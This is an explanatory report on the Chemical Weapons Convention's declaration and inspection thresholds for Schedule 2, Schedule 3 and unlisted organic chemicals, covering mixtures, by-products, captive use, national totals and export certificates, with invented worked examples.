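The declaration threshold is 1 kg for BZ, 100 kg for the rest of part A, and one tonne for the precursors in part B. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, a US government guide for companies, lists the other part A chemicals as PFIB, a toxic gas, and Amiton, a relative of the nerve agent VX.

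The thresholds for precursors are ten times as high as those for PFIB and Amiton, which makes sense because PFIB and Amiton are already dangerous, while a precursor needs at least one more reaction to become an agent.

That difference cannot explain the hundredfold step between BZ and the other chemicals in part A, since all of them are toxic. The drafts give no reasons for BZ's low threshold, but it is probably so low because BZ incapacitates people in very small doses and has hardly any legitimate market, so a strict rule burdens almost nobody. In effect, the negotiators treated BZ much like a Schedule 1 chemical. Its inspection threshold of 10 kg is also the maximum amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that a facility may make in a year, unless it is the state's single small-scale facility.

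### The tenfold gap between declaration and inspection

Setting the inspection threshold above the declaration threshold saves inspectors a lot of work. In 2024, the OPCW spent 755 inspector-days on its 42 Schedule 2 inspections, about 18 per inspection, compared with about eight for a site that makes unlisted chemicals. Roughly half of the declared Schedule 2 sites are below the inspection threshold. Inspecting each of them once at the same rate would take about 4,100 inspector-days, nearly twice what the OPCW spent on all its industry inspections that year.

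The saving does not explain why the inspection threshold is exactly ten times the declaration threshold in every tier. The effects of this ratio are also uneven. A plant that uses 9 kg of BZ a year must declare but receives no routine inspections, just like one that uses nine tonnes of a precursor. By contrast, a Schedule 1 facility that makes 9 kg of agent is under systematic inspection.

Plants above the declaration threshold but below the inspection threshold still declare their production capacity and the purpose of their work, so the Secretariat can see when a plant handling a small amount of the chemical could handle much more.

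### A site judged year by year

Suppose a site has two plants, A and B, which consume the same part B precursor. The figures are invented, and the firm correctly forecasts each year's consumption.

| Year | Plant A (tonnes) | Plant B (tonnes) | Must the state declare the site? | Can inspectors visit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Only in the forecast for Year 2 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
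| 3 | 6 | 6 | Yes | Only after the forecast for Year 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

In Year 1 the site consumes 1.6 tonnes, but neither plant exceeds one tonne, so that year's activity does not require a site declaration. The consumption still counts toward the national totals. The state first declares the site that autumn, when it forecasts six tonnes at Plant A for Year 2.

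In Year 3 the site consumes 12 tonnes, but neither plant consumes more than 10. On a plain reading of paragraph 12, the site becomes open to inspection late that year, once the state has forecast that Plant A alone will consume 12 tonnes in Year 4.

The site stops using the precursor after Year 5. Inspectors can still visit until the end of Year 7, because Year 4 remains one of the previous three calendar years until then. In Year 8 the largest quantity in the previous three years is the two tonnes from Year 5, which is enough for a declaration but not for an inspection. From Year 9 the site is no longer subject to declaration or inspection under the Schedule 2 rules.

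### Common mistakes

Adding the two plants' quantities together would wrongly put this site over the declaration threshold in Year 1 and the inspection threshold in Year 3. The mistake is easy to make because Part VII refers to sites with "one or more plants" above the threshold, which can be misread as an instruction to add them up, and because states do add up a whole site's output for unlisted chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its inspection thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals "aggregate" quantities but does not use the word for Schedule 2.

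Declaration errors can lead to inspections of sites that are not inspectable. The OPCW reports three such inspections in 2024, although all three were at sites declared for unlisted chemicals.

A state that forgets the look-back makes the opposite mistake and stops declaring too early. In the example, it would send nothing after Year 5. According to the OPCW's handbook, several states do this when a site stops work or falls below the threshold. The Secretariat then cannot tell whether the plant has become less active or the government has left it out by accident. Under the handbook, a state should keep making Schedule 2 declarations for as long as the plant exceeded the threshold in any of the three previous years, even if the latest figure is zero. The handbook also encourages states to report voluntarily that a site has ceased its declarable work.

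Some states discover a Schedule 2 site only after it has been operating for years, and then submit just the latest declaration. Inspectors sometimes learn of the missing years during their first visit. Under the handbook, the state should correct every earlier declaration that wrongly omitted the site, including the national totals, as far as the company's records allow.

When a mistake or omission leaves it unclear whether inspectors can visit, the Secretariat asks the state for clarification. It sends a reminder after 60 days. If 90 days pass without a reply, it informs the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that supervises the OPCW's work.

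### What a declaration contains

A Schedule 2 declaration describes the site, each plant above the threshold, and each chemical. Other member states can ask the Secretariat for part of this information.

| Level | What the state declares | What other members can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Name, owner or operator, and address; number of plants also declared under the Schedule 3 rules | All of it |
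| Plant | Name and owner or operator; building; main activities; whether it produces, processes or consumes the chemical; whether it is dedicated or multipurpose; other activities such as storage; production capacity | All except the building, the dedicated or multipurpose status, and the capacity |
| Chemical | Name, formula and registry number; amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported; purposes and types of product or customer; countries of direct export | Name, formula and registry number |

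Another government can therefore learn which company handles which precursor, and where, but not how much it uses or could make. The restriction protects commercial secrets, but it leaves comparing a plant's output with its capacity almost entirely to the Secretariat.

A state's initial declaration, made when it joins the treaty, gives amounts for each of the previous three years. Later annual declarations of past activities cover only the year just ended. The forecast gives expected amounts and when the work will take place, preferably to within three months. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025), used for forecasts, follows the same order of site, plant and chemical, and includes a flow chart to help a firm determine whether it must declare.

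Many governments file late. Of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

### The first inspection and later visits

A site above the inspection threshold must receive an initial inspection. If a state declared the site after the treaty's first three years, the inspection is due within one year of the state first declaring production, processing or consumption. In the example, the state first declares consumption two years before Plant A exceeds ten tonnes, so a literal reading would put the deadline a year before the plant crosses the inspection threshold. The sensible reading is that the year begins when a declaration first shows a quantity above that threshold.

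The Secretariat chooses the date so that the company cannot predict it. During the inspection, the inspectors and the state draft a facility agreement, which specifies how often and how closely inspectors will examine the site in future. The state and the OPCW must conclude the agreement within 90 days after the inspection, unless the state and the Secretariat agree that they do not need one.

The inspectors also assess the risk that the site poses to the treaty. Paragraph 18 lists five matters for them to consider:

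- the toxicity of the scheduled chemicals and of any end-products
- the quantity of scheduled chemicals usually in store
- the quantity of feedstock for those chemicals usually in store
- the production capacity of the Schedule 2 plants
- how readily the site could begin to produce, store or fill toxic chemicals, where filling means loading them into munitions or containers

These factors do not include the annual quantity that made the site inspectable. A plant that uses 12 tonnes of a precursor on a single-purpose line and stores little may therefore warrant fewer inspections than one that uses 11 tonnes and keeps a large stock beside versatile equipment. This corrects some of the crudeness of a tonnage threshold, but only for sites above it. A versatile plant that uses three tonnes never receives the initial inspection that would include this assessment.

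Paragraph 18 does not weight the five criteria, and it allows inspectors to consider others. When the Secretariat later chooses sites, it must consider the same general risks, the facility agreement and the results of earlier visits, but Part VII has no formula for calculating the number of inspections from these factors.

Each site can receive at most two inspections a year, not counting challenge inspections, but this limit hardly matters at present. The 42 inspections in 2024 were at 42 different sites, and at that rate inspectors would need more than five years to visit all 229 sites.

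### Talks on choosing Schedule 2 sites

Because there are so few visits to distribute, the method of selecting sites matters far more than the two-visit limit. In 2024, member states discussed Schedule 2 site selection and the method of risk assessment in the Industry Cluster, their informal consultations on the rules for the chemical industry. The OPCW lists both among the topics of that year's three meetings but gives no outcome.

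In March 2026, Ambassador Mohamed Basri of Morocco reported to the Executive Council on the latest round of consultations about industry. The verification items in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) contain no decision on how to select Schedule 2 sites.

Inspectors visited 49 Schedule 2 facilities in 2025, seven more than in 2024, while the total number of industry inspections stayed at 200, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

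## Counting mixtures, by-products and intermediates

Companies often handle scheduled chemicals in mixtures, so the weight they compare with a threshold depends on what they count. Several of the best flame retardants for blown foam are Schedule 2B precursors, according to the OPCW (2023). Demand for such chemicals has grown in some cases because foam makers replaced ozone-depleting substances with more flammable ones.

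Suppose a foam maker blends 15 tonnes a year of a liquid that is one-fifth flame retardant. Under the current international rules, there is nothing to declare because the retardant is too dilute to count. If all the liquid counted, the plant would be above the ten-tonne inspection threshold. If only the three tonnes of retardant counted, the state would have to declare the site, but inspectors would not routinely visit.

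Whether a mixture is subject to declaration or inspection depends on its weight and concentration. Only the weight of the chemical itself counts. In an example from the OPCW's handbook, a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a precursor reports 7.80 tonnes, which is below the inspection threshold even though the whole solution weighs more than the threshold. A mixture that is dilute enough is exempt.

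### The limits for dilute mixtures

Paragraph 5 of Part VII, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, but the treaty text does not define low concentration as a percentage. A mixture is not exempt if "the ease of recovery" of the chemical and its total weight pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. Both factors matter because a weapons maker needs enough of the chemical and must be able to separate it from the mixture.

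The negotiators left it to the Conference of the States Parties to set the figures. In July 1999 the Conference decided that both the amount of a chemical in a mixture and its concentration would determine whether a state had to declare a site. In May 2000, in decision C-V/DEC.19, it exempted mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical, and asked states to apply this limit by 1 January 2002.

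A concentration limit for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A followed only in December 2009, in decision C-14/DEC.4. Mixtures containing 1 per cent or less are exempt from declaration. Mixtures containing more than 1 and up to 10 per cent are exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and one tonne for the others. The ordinary declaration thresholds apply above 10 per cent.

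The table applies these limits to invented quantities. In each row the weight of the chemical stays the same and only the concentration changes. The Schedule 2 rows assume that one plant handles the whole amount in a year, and the last two rows refer to production.

| Chemical and yearly weight | In a 5% mixture | In a 20% mixture | In a 40% mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BZ, 5 kg | Exempt | Declare | Declare |
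| Other Schedule 2A, 500 kg | Exempt | Declare | Declare |
| Other Schedule 2A, 2 tonnes | Declare; open to inspection | Declare; open to inspection | Declare; open to inspection |
| Schedule 2B, 12 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt | Declare; open to inspection |
| Schedule 3, 40 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt | Declare |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, 250 tonnes | Declare; open to inspection | Declare; open to inspection | Declare; open to inspection |

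The 12 tonnes of precursor would be in 60 tonnes of the 20 per cent mixture but 30 tonnes of the 40 per cent mixture, so the plant that handles more liquid is the one that does not have to declare it. This makes sense if the precursor is harder to recover from the more dilute mixture, but concentration is only a rough guide to that, because recovery also depends on what else is in the mixture.

The 30 per cent limit also takes no account of total weight, which paragraph 5 mentions. The Schedule 2A rule does take account of weight, so it is closer to the treaty's wording. Under its middle step, a plant that handles a mixture of between 1 and 10 per cent has nothing to declare until it reaches the inspection threshold, so in this range there are almost no sites that states declare but inspectors do not visit.

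The last row is the same throughout because the Conference has set no concentration limit for unlisted organic chemicals. Four respondents to a US consultation asked for one. They found it inconsistent that US rules ignored Schedule 3 chemicals in mixtures unless their concentration was high, but counted less dangerous unlisted chemicals at any concentration. The US government refused because the treaty does not specifically provide for such an exemption.

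Stricter limits apply to trade with countries outside the treaty. Since April 2000, members may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to these countries or receive any from them, and the exemption for mixtures containing part B chemicals covers concentrations up to 10 per cent instead of 30. A company could therefore blend a 20 per cent mixture of a part B precursor without declaring it, but could not sell drums of it to a customer in Egypt or Israel. Consumer goods packaged for retail sale are exempt from the trade ban.

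### Why agreement took so long

The Conference's decisions mention the risk from Schedule 2A chemicals, the economic and administrative costs of new rules, and the aim of treating states alike, but they do not record which governments gave most weight to each. An American consultation in 1999 shows one country's side of the conflict more clearly.

That July the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration proposed two limits for Schedule 2 mixtures, 10 per cent for production, consumption and trade, and 30 per cent for processing. According to its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), one respondent objected that two limits would complicate compliance and put American companies at a disadvantage, because other major chemical producers and traders had already adopted a uniform 30 per cent. The Bureau agreed, and added that the proposal would have affected customers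 who posed no risk to the treaty. In December it adopted 30 per cent for all of Schedule 2, including the toxic chemicals in part A.

If a government chose a strict limit on its own, its companies would have to do paperwork that their foreign competitors avoided. A common limit would solve that problem, but governments with looser rules would have to tighten them and find more sites to declare.

Domestic law was a further obstacle in the United States, where a 1998 statute excluded Schedule 3 mixtures below 80 per cent. The Bureau, which issued its rules in December 1999, had acknowledged that a lower international limit would require Congress to amend the statute. Less than five months after those rules, the Conference chose 30 per cent. A plant that made 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at a concentration of 60 per cent would have had to declare under the international guideline but not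 under the American rules.

For Schedule 2A, the Conference asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board for advice in 2000 and hoped to decide the following year. The Board gave its technical views in February 2001. In April 2008 a conference reviewing the treaty noted "with concern" that the matter was still unresolved. Governments took almost nine years to agree after receiving the Board's views, so a lack of scientific advice was probably not the main difficulty.

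The differences persisted for some time after the 2009 agreement. States were to apply the new limits "as soon as practicable", without a fixed date like the one the Conference had set in 2000. More than thirteen years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the American concentration threshold for Schedule 2A mixtures for trade, production, processing and consumption. It said the change brought its rules into "further alignment" with the international guidelines. The Secretariat was still checking on other governments' progress in July 2025, when it issued the OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

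### Unwanted by-products

Some plants unintentionally make small amounts of a scheduled chemical as a by-product of the reaction that forms their main product. Production under the treaty does not depend on the operator's intent, so these by-products can count toward the thresholds.

The concentration limits for Schedules 2 and 3 deal with many such cases. For example, a plant making a Schedule 3 chemical may also form a small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical. According to a note in the OPCW's handbook, the low-concentration rules determine which of the two regimes applies.

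The limits above do not cover by-products on Schedule 1. During the American consultation, four respondents asked for a concentration limit so that companies would not have to trace tiny amounts of these chemicals through complicated products and waste. One worried that a plant might exceed the limit of 10 kg a year through by-products alone.

The Bureau of Export Administration responded with a national rule that counts the quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical as zero when it is an unavoidable by-product or impurity at a concentration of up to 0.5 per cent. The Bureau argued that without the rule, industries unrelated to chemical weapons would face an inspection system meant for facilities that make these chemicals deliberately.

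States faced a similar question internationally over castor oil. Ricin, a Schedule 1 toxin, comes from the castor plant, so they had to decide whether mills that press the beans for oil should report as Schedule 1 producers. The Conference referred the question to the Scientific Advisory Board in December 1997 and later to a meeting of experts. In May 2000 the Conference decided that castor oil processing plants did not have to report under Schedule 1. The decision avoided setting a percentage for ricin, but it resolved the problem for only one industry.

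### Intermediates and captive use

A plant may make a scheduled chemical and consume it in a later step of the same process, which is called captive use. For example, it might turn chemical A into scheduled chemical B, then B into its product C, without ever taking B out of the pipework. The plant has made and consumed B even if it never sold, stored or weighed it.

In November 2004 the Conference decided that making B counts as production if B is stable enough for someone to isolate it, even if the plant does not normally do so. The same applies to by-products and waste that a plant forms and consumes within the process. The Conference was concerned that states would otherwise apply the treaty unevenly. Under the decision, a plant that pipes B straight to the next reaction faces the same declaration rules as one that stores the same amount in a tank.

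Some chemicals exist only for an instant as one molecule changes into another. In 2003 the Conference excluded these "transient intermediates", which nobody could isolate even by stopping the process or dismantling the plant. Whether an intermediate counts therefore depends on its chemistry, not on how the operator runs the plant.

A company may not have measured a captive intermediate, so the OPCW's handbook allows a theoretical calculation for Schedule 2. If each tonne of C requires 0.8 tonnes of the intermediate B, a plant that made 20 tonnes of C in a year must have made about 16 tonnes of B, plus any it lost along the way. Companies can calculate concentrations in a similar way, from what enters and leaves the process.

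Concentration can also change between the reaction and the finished product. Under the Conference's 2003 decision, production includes any purification in the same plant. If a reaction forms a Schedule 3 chemical at 20 per cent and the same plant then purifies it to 90 per cent, the plant cannot avoid declaring it on the grounds that the chemical was too dilute when it formed and that purification is only processing, which does not count for Schedule 3. The Conference acknowledged then, and again in 2004, that states still needed to work on how to determine low concentrations.

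In 2005 the Conference extended the captive-use rule to Schedule 1, although the Scientific Advisory Board knew of no process that used a Schedule 1 chemical in this way. The rule could have more serious consequences for Schedule 1, because an intermediate that counts as production also counts towards the limits on how much a facility may make. A future medicine might need a process that exceeded those limits, so the Conference told the Executive Council to act promptly if a state asked to amend them for such a process.

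### National totals

National totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals follow the same concentration limits as site declarations, but the weight threshold applies to the whole country instead of a single plant. Under guidelines that the Conference adopted in 2002, a state reports a Schedule 2 activity, or the import or export of a Schedule 3 chemical, when the national total for the year exceeds the declaration threshold for that chemical. The total includes imports and exports by traders as well as manufacturers.

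The state must also break its trade down by country. If it exported 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, including 25 tonnes to one customer state, it can report the 25 tonnes as "<30 tonnes" but still counts the exact amount in the total. According to the handbook, states have not yet agreed on guidelines for national production of Schedule 3 chemicals.

The guidelines cover how states report data but not how they collect it. Suppose two countries each have 20 companies that each import ten tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical. If one government asks every company for its figures and the other asks only companies that import more than 30 tonnes, the first will report 200 tonnes and the second will report nothing. Different collection rules can also cause one country's reported exports to differ from another's reported imports.

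The UK government sets no minimum quantity for the figures it collects for the national totals. In 2024 it received these figures from 257 organisations, but declarations of past activity from only nine for Schedule 2 and one for Schedule 3. The American rules of 1999 required companies to report imports and exports of these chemicals only above certain quantities. Britain would therefore have more reporting organisations than a country with the same companies but a minimum quantity, and comparing the two numbers would make British trade look more widespread.

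Britain's totals may also be larger because they leave out less. Counts of declared sites are easier to compare because every state is supposed to apply the treaty's thresholds, but the comparison is still unreliable where governments use different concentration limits.

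## Applying the high tonnages for Schedule 3 commodity chemicals

In the OPCW's text of the treaty, Schedule 3 has 17 entries. Four are toxic chemicals: phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, cyanogen chloride and chloropicrin. The other 13 are precursors: three compounds that contain phosphorus and chlorine, four phosphites, three compounds that contain sulfur and chlorine, and three ethanolamines.

The risk criteria for Schedules 2 and 3 overlap, since a precursor that is important for making a Schedule 1 chemical could qualify for either. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* distinguishes the two schedules partly by the scale of commercial production.

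### The scale of ordinary production

Manufacturers use phosgene to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. They use hydrogen cyanide to make nylon, acrylic glass and cyanide salts for gold mining. Triethanolamine is an ingredient in cosmetics, detergents and cement additives.

The treaty's highest reporting range for a single Schedule 3 chemical at one site is "above 100,000 tonnes" a year. A plant running continuously at 100,000 tonnes a year makes 30 tonnes in less than three hours. It would pass the one-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors in about five minutes and the one-kilogram threshold for BZ in under a second.

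A threshold of 30 tonnes already covers every large producer, so lowering it to kilograms would mainly add laboratories, pilot plants and firms that make small batches. A kilogram threshold that also covered consumption would add many more sites, because every cosmetics factory that reacts a few drums of triethanolamine with another ingredient would have to report. Counting only production therefore probably exempts more companies than the high tonnage does.

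### From 30 tonnes to 200 tonnes

Paragraph 3 of Part VIII of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare a site if at least one plant there made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous calendar year, or is expected to in the next. The threshold applies to each chemical separately, so 20 tonnes of phosgene and 20 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide from the same plant do not require a declaration.

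The wording of the inspection test in paragraph 12 is harder to apply. Inspectors can visit a declared site that made more than "200 tonnes aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold". This could mean the site's combined output of all Schedule 3 chemicals that each exceeded 30 tonnes, or its output of a single chemical across all its plants.

The table applies both readings to three invented sites. Each chemical comes from a single plant.

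| Site | Phosgene | Phosphorus trichloride | Triethanolamine | Adding the chemicals together | Taking each chemical separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 190 tonnes: no inspection | Largest is 100 tonnes: no inspection |
| B | 120 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 220 tonnes: open to inspection | Largest is 120 tonnes: no inspection |
| C | 210 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 310 tonnes: open to inspection | Largest is 210 tonnes: open to inspection |

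At all three sites the state declares phosgene and phosphorus trichloride but not triethanolamine. The 25 tonnes of triethanolamine do not count towards the 200 tonnes on either reading. Site A made 215 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals altogether, so leaving out the triethanolamine brings its total down to 190 tonnes, below the threshold.

The United States applies the inspection threshold to each chemical separately. Under *Part 716* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a site is open to inspection only if its declared plants together made more than 200 tonnes of "a Schedule 3 chemical". The total excludes plants that made 30 tonnes or less, according to *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. If three plants on a site made 110, 80 and 25 tonnes of phosgene, the total for inspection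 would be 190 tonnes, which is below the threshold, although the site made 215.

The American reading fits the treaty better, though the text is not conclusive. Paragraph 12 refers to a "chemical" in the singular. The treaty uses the plural where it clearly adds different chemicals together, as in the one-tonne national ceiling for Schedule 1.

The reporting ranges support the same reading. A state reports each chemical separately, and the lowest range is 30 to 200 tonnes, so Sites A and B would submit the same ranges for the same two chemicals. If the test added chemicals together, the Secretariat could not tell from the declarations that inspectors could visit Site B but not Site A. Testing each chemical separately avoids this problem, because the range then shows whether a site is open to inspection.

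In July 2026, the eCFR still listed the American concentration limit for Schedule 3 mixtures as 80 per cent, compared with 30 per cent internationally.

### What the declaration and the visit cover

A Schedule 3 declaration gives the site's name, owner and address, and the name, location and main activities of each plant above the threshold. For each chemical, it gives the production range and the purpose. Unlike a Schedule 2 declaration, it omits production capacity. Other member states can obtain the names and the site's address, but not the production range or the purpose.

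The ranges also limit how often a state must update its forecast. Under the OPCW's handbook, a site that expects to exceed its production forecast for a chemical needs a further declaration only if the increase moves it into a higher range. A plant could forecast 1,100 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and make 9,000 without leaving the range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

The Secretariat picks Schedule 3 sites for inspection at random, weighting the selection for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. Each country has a yearly cap on inspections. Unlike Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites have no deadline for a first inspection.

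Inspectors also have a narrower task than at Schedule 2 sites, because Part VIII omits the aim of verifying that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. At a phosgene producer, for example, they have no specific duty to find out where the phosgene went.

### The case against the high tonnages

The declaration threshold of 30 tonnes is a small amount for a commodity producer but would be a large one for a weapons programme. If, for illustration, a precursor yielded half its weight in nerve agent, a plant could make enough precursor for 15 tonnes of agent without exceeding the threshold. That is fifteen times the national ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals.

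A programme could also avoid making the chemical by buying it from a large producer, since Schedule 3 does not count consumption and the producer's declaration does not name its customers. A producer that sold 100 tonnes to a weapons programme out of an annual output of 50,000 would stay in the same production range.

A lower declaration threshold would do little about such purchases, since the seller already produces far more than the present threshold. It would not make a government declare a secret plant either, but failing to declare a plant that makes, say, 20 tonnes a year would itself breach the treaty. At present, a government that discovers such a plant abroad has to show that its purpose is prohibited, which is much harder than proving that a declaration is missing.

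The reporting burden on small producers, nearly all of them presumably innocent, weighs against that advantage. The 30-tonne figure seems defensible as a way to find the main producers of a commodity, but not as a measure of danger. Counting consumption would address the risk from purchases more directly, but it would cover far more companies, and inspectors would have to verify the use of chemicals that thousands of factories buy routinely.

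### Other ways to follow the chemicals

Some buyers come under other parts of the treaty. A company that uses phosphorus trichloride to make more than a tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor in a year has a Schedule 2 site. If it makes more than 30 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical that contains phosphorus, its state must declare the site for that product. Phosgene raises less difficulty than most Schedule 3 chemicals. Because it is dangerous to transport, companies usually consume it where they make it, and the captive-use rule still counts that output as production. The gap is wider for chemicals that are easy to transport, such as triethanolamine.

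A country that imports only 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year reports nothing itself, but if its supplier country exported more than 30 tonnes altogether, the supplier's national totals list the importer as a destination. The Secretariat can then see that some of the chemical went there, but not which company received it.

The OPCW calls mismatches between declared imports and exports a "long-standing issue" in its handbook. Some arise because states lack laws that would let their officials collect the data, or because traders and customs officers do not know about the rules. Others have innocent causes, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January, or a mistake over units. In 2008 the Conference adopted voluntary guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements and exclude goods in transit. The Secretariat compares the two sides' figures and writes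 to both governments when the figures differ, although most mismatches probably have nothing to do with weapons.

National authorities may collect more information than they report to the OPCW. In the United States, plant sites and trading companies must report their imports and exports of a Schedule 3 chemical by country once they trade more than 30 tonnes of it in a year, according to the eCFR. The reports do not show what domestic customers do with the chemical.

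The general purpose criterion has no such gaps in law, but it produces no information. A government can prosecute or request a challenge inspection only after someone suspects a prohibited purpose, through intelligence, a customs check or a supplier's report. The other controls help mainly by making such suspicion more likely.

### Exports to countries outside the treaty

The quantity thresholds do not apply to exports to non-members. Before a British company can sell even one drum of phosphorus trichloride to a buyer in Egypt, a non-member, the British government must obtain an end-use certificate from the Egyptian authorities. The treaty requires no certificate for a sale to a buyer in a member state, even one of 10,000 tonnes.

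The certificate must specify the type and quantity of the chemical, its use, and the end-user's name and address. It must also state that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. In November 1998 the Conference decided that a competent government authority in the receiving country must issue the certificate. To close a loophole for middlemen, it also required importing trading firms to name the actual end-user before the exporting state authorises the sale.

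In May 2001 the Conference decided that products containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, and consumer goods in retail or individual packaging, do not need a certificate. States may apply stricter rules. The certificate requirement covers only exports, so a member may import Schedule 3 chemicals from a non-member without one.

A certificate is useful against a private buyer who wants to deceive both governments. It offers much less protection if the receiving government itself wants the weapons, because that government is vouching for itself. The exporting state keeps the certificate and does not have to send it to the Secretariat, so the OPCW cannot routinely compare certificates from different suppliers to the same buyer.

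The treaty required the Conference to consider after five years, in 2002, whether further measures were needed on exports to countries outside the treaty. The handbook's 2022 revision lists no measure on these exports later than the 2001 exemptions. Only four countries are still outside the treaty, so the question now affects little of the world's trade.

### Why chlorine is on no Schedule

Chlorine seems to meet the criteria for Schedule 3. Armies used it in the First World War, attackers have used it in Syria, and industry makes it in enormous quantities for water treatment, plastics and other chemicals. Governments must take the criteria into account, but meeting them does not automatically put a chemical on the list.

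The treaty gives no reason for leaving chlorine off the schedules. Scale is the most likely reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because phosgene is listed and is also a bulk commodity. Phosgene mostly stays inside chemical works, whereas chlorine goes to waterworks and other users in almost every country. Chlorine also contains no carbon, so the rules for unlisted organic chemicals do not apply to it. A plant that makes only chlorine therefore has nothing to declare, however much it produces.

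Listing chlorine on Schedule 3 would oblige states to declare the producers, but not the waterworks, which only consume it. The attackers in Syria used chlorine from cylinders, in amounts far too small to stand out in national totals. The certificate rule covers exports to non-members, so it would not have applied to Syria's imports from members by the time of the Douma attack in April 2018, because Syria had joined the treaty in 2013. The Syrian government could lawfully keep chlorine for treating water, and a ban on holding the gas would have deprived civilians of a way to make their water safe. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use chlorine as a weapon.

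## Deciding which plants making unlisted organic chemicals must declare

Part IX of the Verification Annex uses tonnage as a proxy for versatile equipment, so whether a state must declare a site that makes no scheduled chemicals depends on which tonnes count toward the threshold.

### The gap that the Schedules left

Mathews (2008), in *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections*, traces the idea of covering plants that make unlisted chemicals to the trial inspections of the late 1980s. Some governments held these inspections at multipurpose plants and at plants making organophosphorus pesticides. The plants did not make scheduled chemicals, but their operators could readily have adapted them to do so. Iraq was using both kinds of plant in its weapons programme at the time. By 1990, Mathews says, negotiators recognised a "verification gap" and saw that they had to go beyond the three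 Schedules.

Companies add fluorine to molecules to make refrigerants and anaesthetic gases, and they use phosphorus chemistry to make insecticides, flame retardants and oil additives. Making nerve agents requires the same broad types of reaction.

Late in the talks, negotiators tried to compare the risk from these plants with that from sites handling scheduled chemicals. They would have had to weigh a small laboratory that makes one gram of sarin a year against a pesticide plant that makes thousands of tonnes and could readily switch to making sarin. According to Mathews, this was too difficult to do in a conference room in Geneva, and the negotiators left it to the future Technical Secretariat. A tonnage threshold allowed governments to list the plants before assessing their risk.

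### Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine

The threshold for PSF chemicals is probably lower because nerve agents and mustard gas contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. According to the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, negotiators concentrated on the processes used to make known warfare agents, mostly nerve and blister agents, and their precursors. A plant that routinely makes organic compounds of these elements has staff who know some of the relevant chemistry, so it is reasonable to require a declaration at a lower tonnage.

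The category is rough, though. Many dyes and medicines contain sulfur but have nothing to do with weapons, while BZ, lewisite and the nitrogen mustards contain none of the three elements. Adding chlorine would have covered lewisite and the nitrogen mustards, but chlorinated organic chemicals are so common that the lower threshold would then have applied to a large part of the industry.

### Which tonnes count

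Paragraph 1 of Part IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the declaration thresholds at 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals across a plant site and 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical at one plant. Neither threshold counts forecast production, so a plant that starts work in January 2025 and makes 5,000 tonnes that year need not appear on the state's list until about the end of March 2026.

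Suppose a site has three small plants, each making a different PSF chemical, and a bulk plant making a solvent that contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The figures below are invented and are in tonnes.

| Year | PSF plant 1 | PSF plant 2 | PSF plant 3 | Bulk plant | Site total | Must the state declare the site? | Can inspectors visit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 175 | No | No |
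| 2 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 80 | 175 | Yes, because of plant 1 | No |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 150 | 225 | Yes, because of the total | Yes |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5,000 | 5,095 | Yes, on both grounds | Yes, because of the total |

The totals for Years 1 and 2 are the same, but in Year 2 plant 1 exceeds 30 tonnes, so the state must declare the site. The site is still not open to routine inspection, because neither plant 1 nor the site as a whole made as much as 200 tonnes. According to the OPCW, states had 4,617 declarable sites of this class at the end of 2024, of which 4,441 were open to inspection. The other 176 are presumably sites like this one in Year 2.

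In Year 3 no PSF plant exceeds its own threshold, but together the PSF plants produce 75 tonnes, which brings the site total above 200 tonnes. Some companies and officials miss this because they treat PSF chemicals as a separate class and leave them out of the total. The OPCW's handbook describes this as a common problem.

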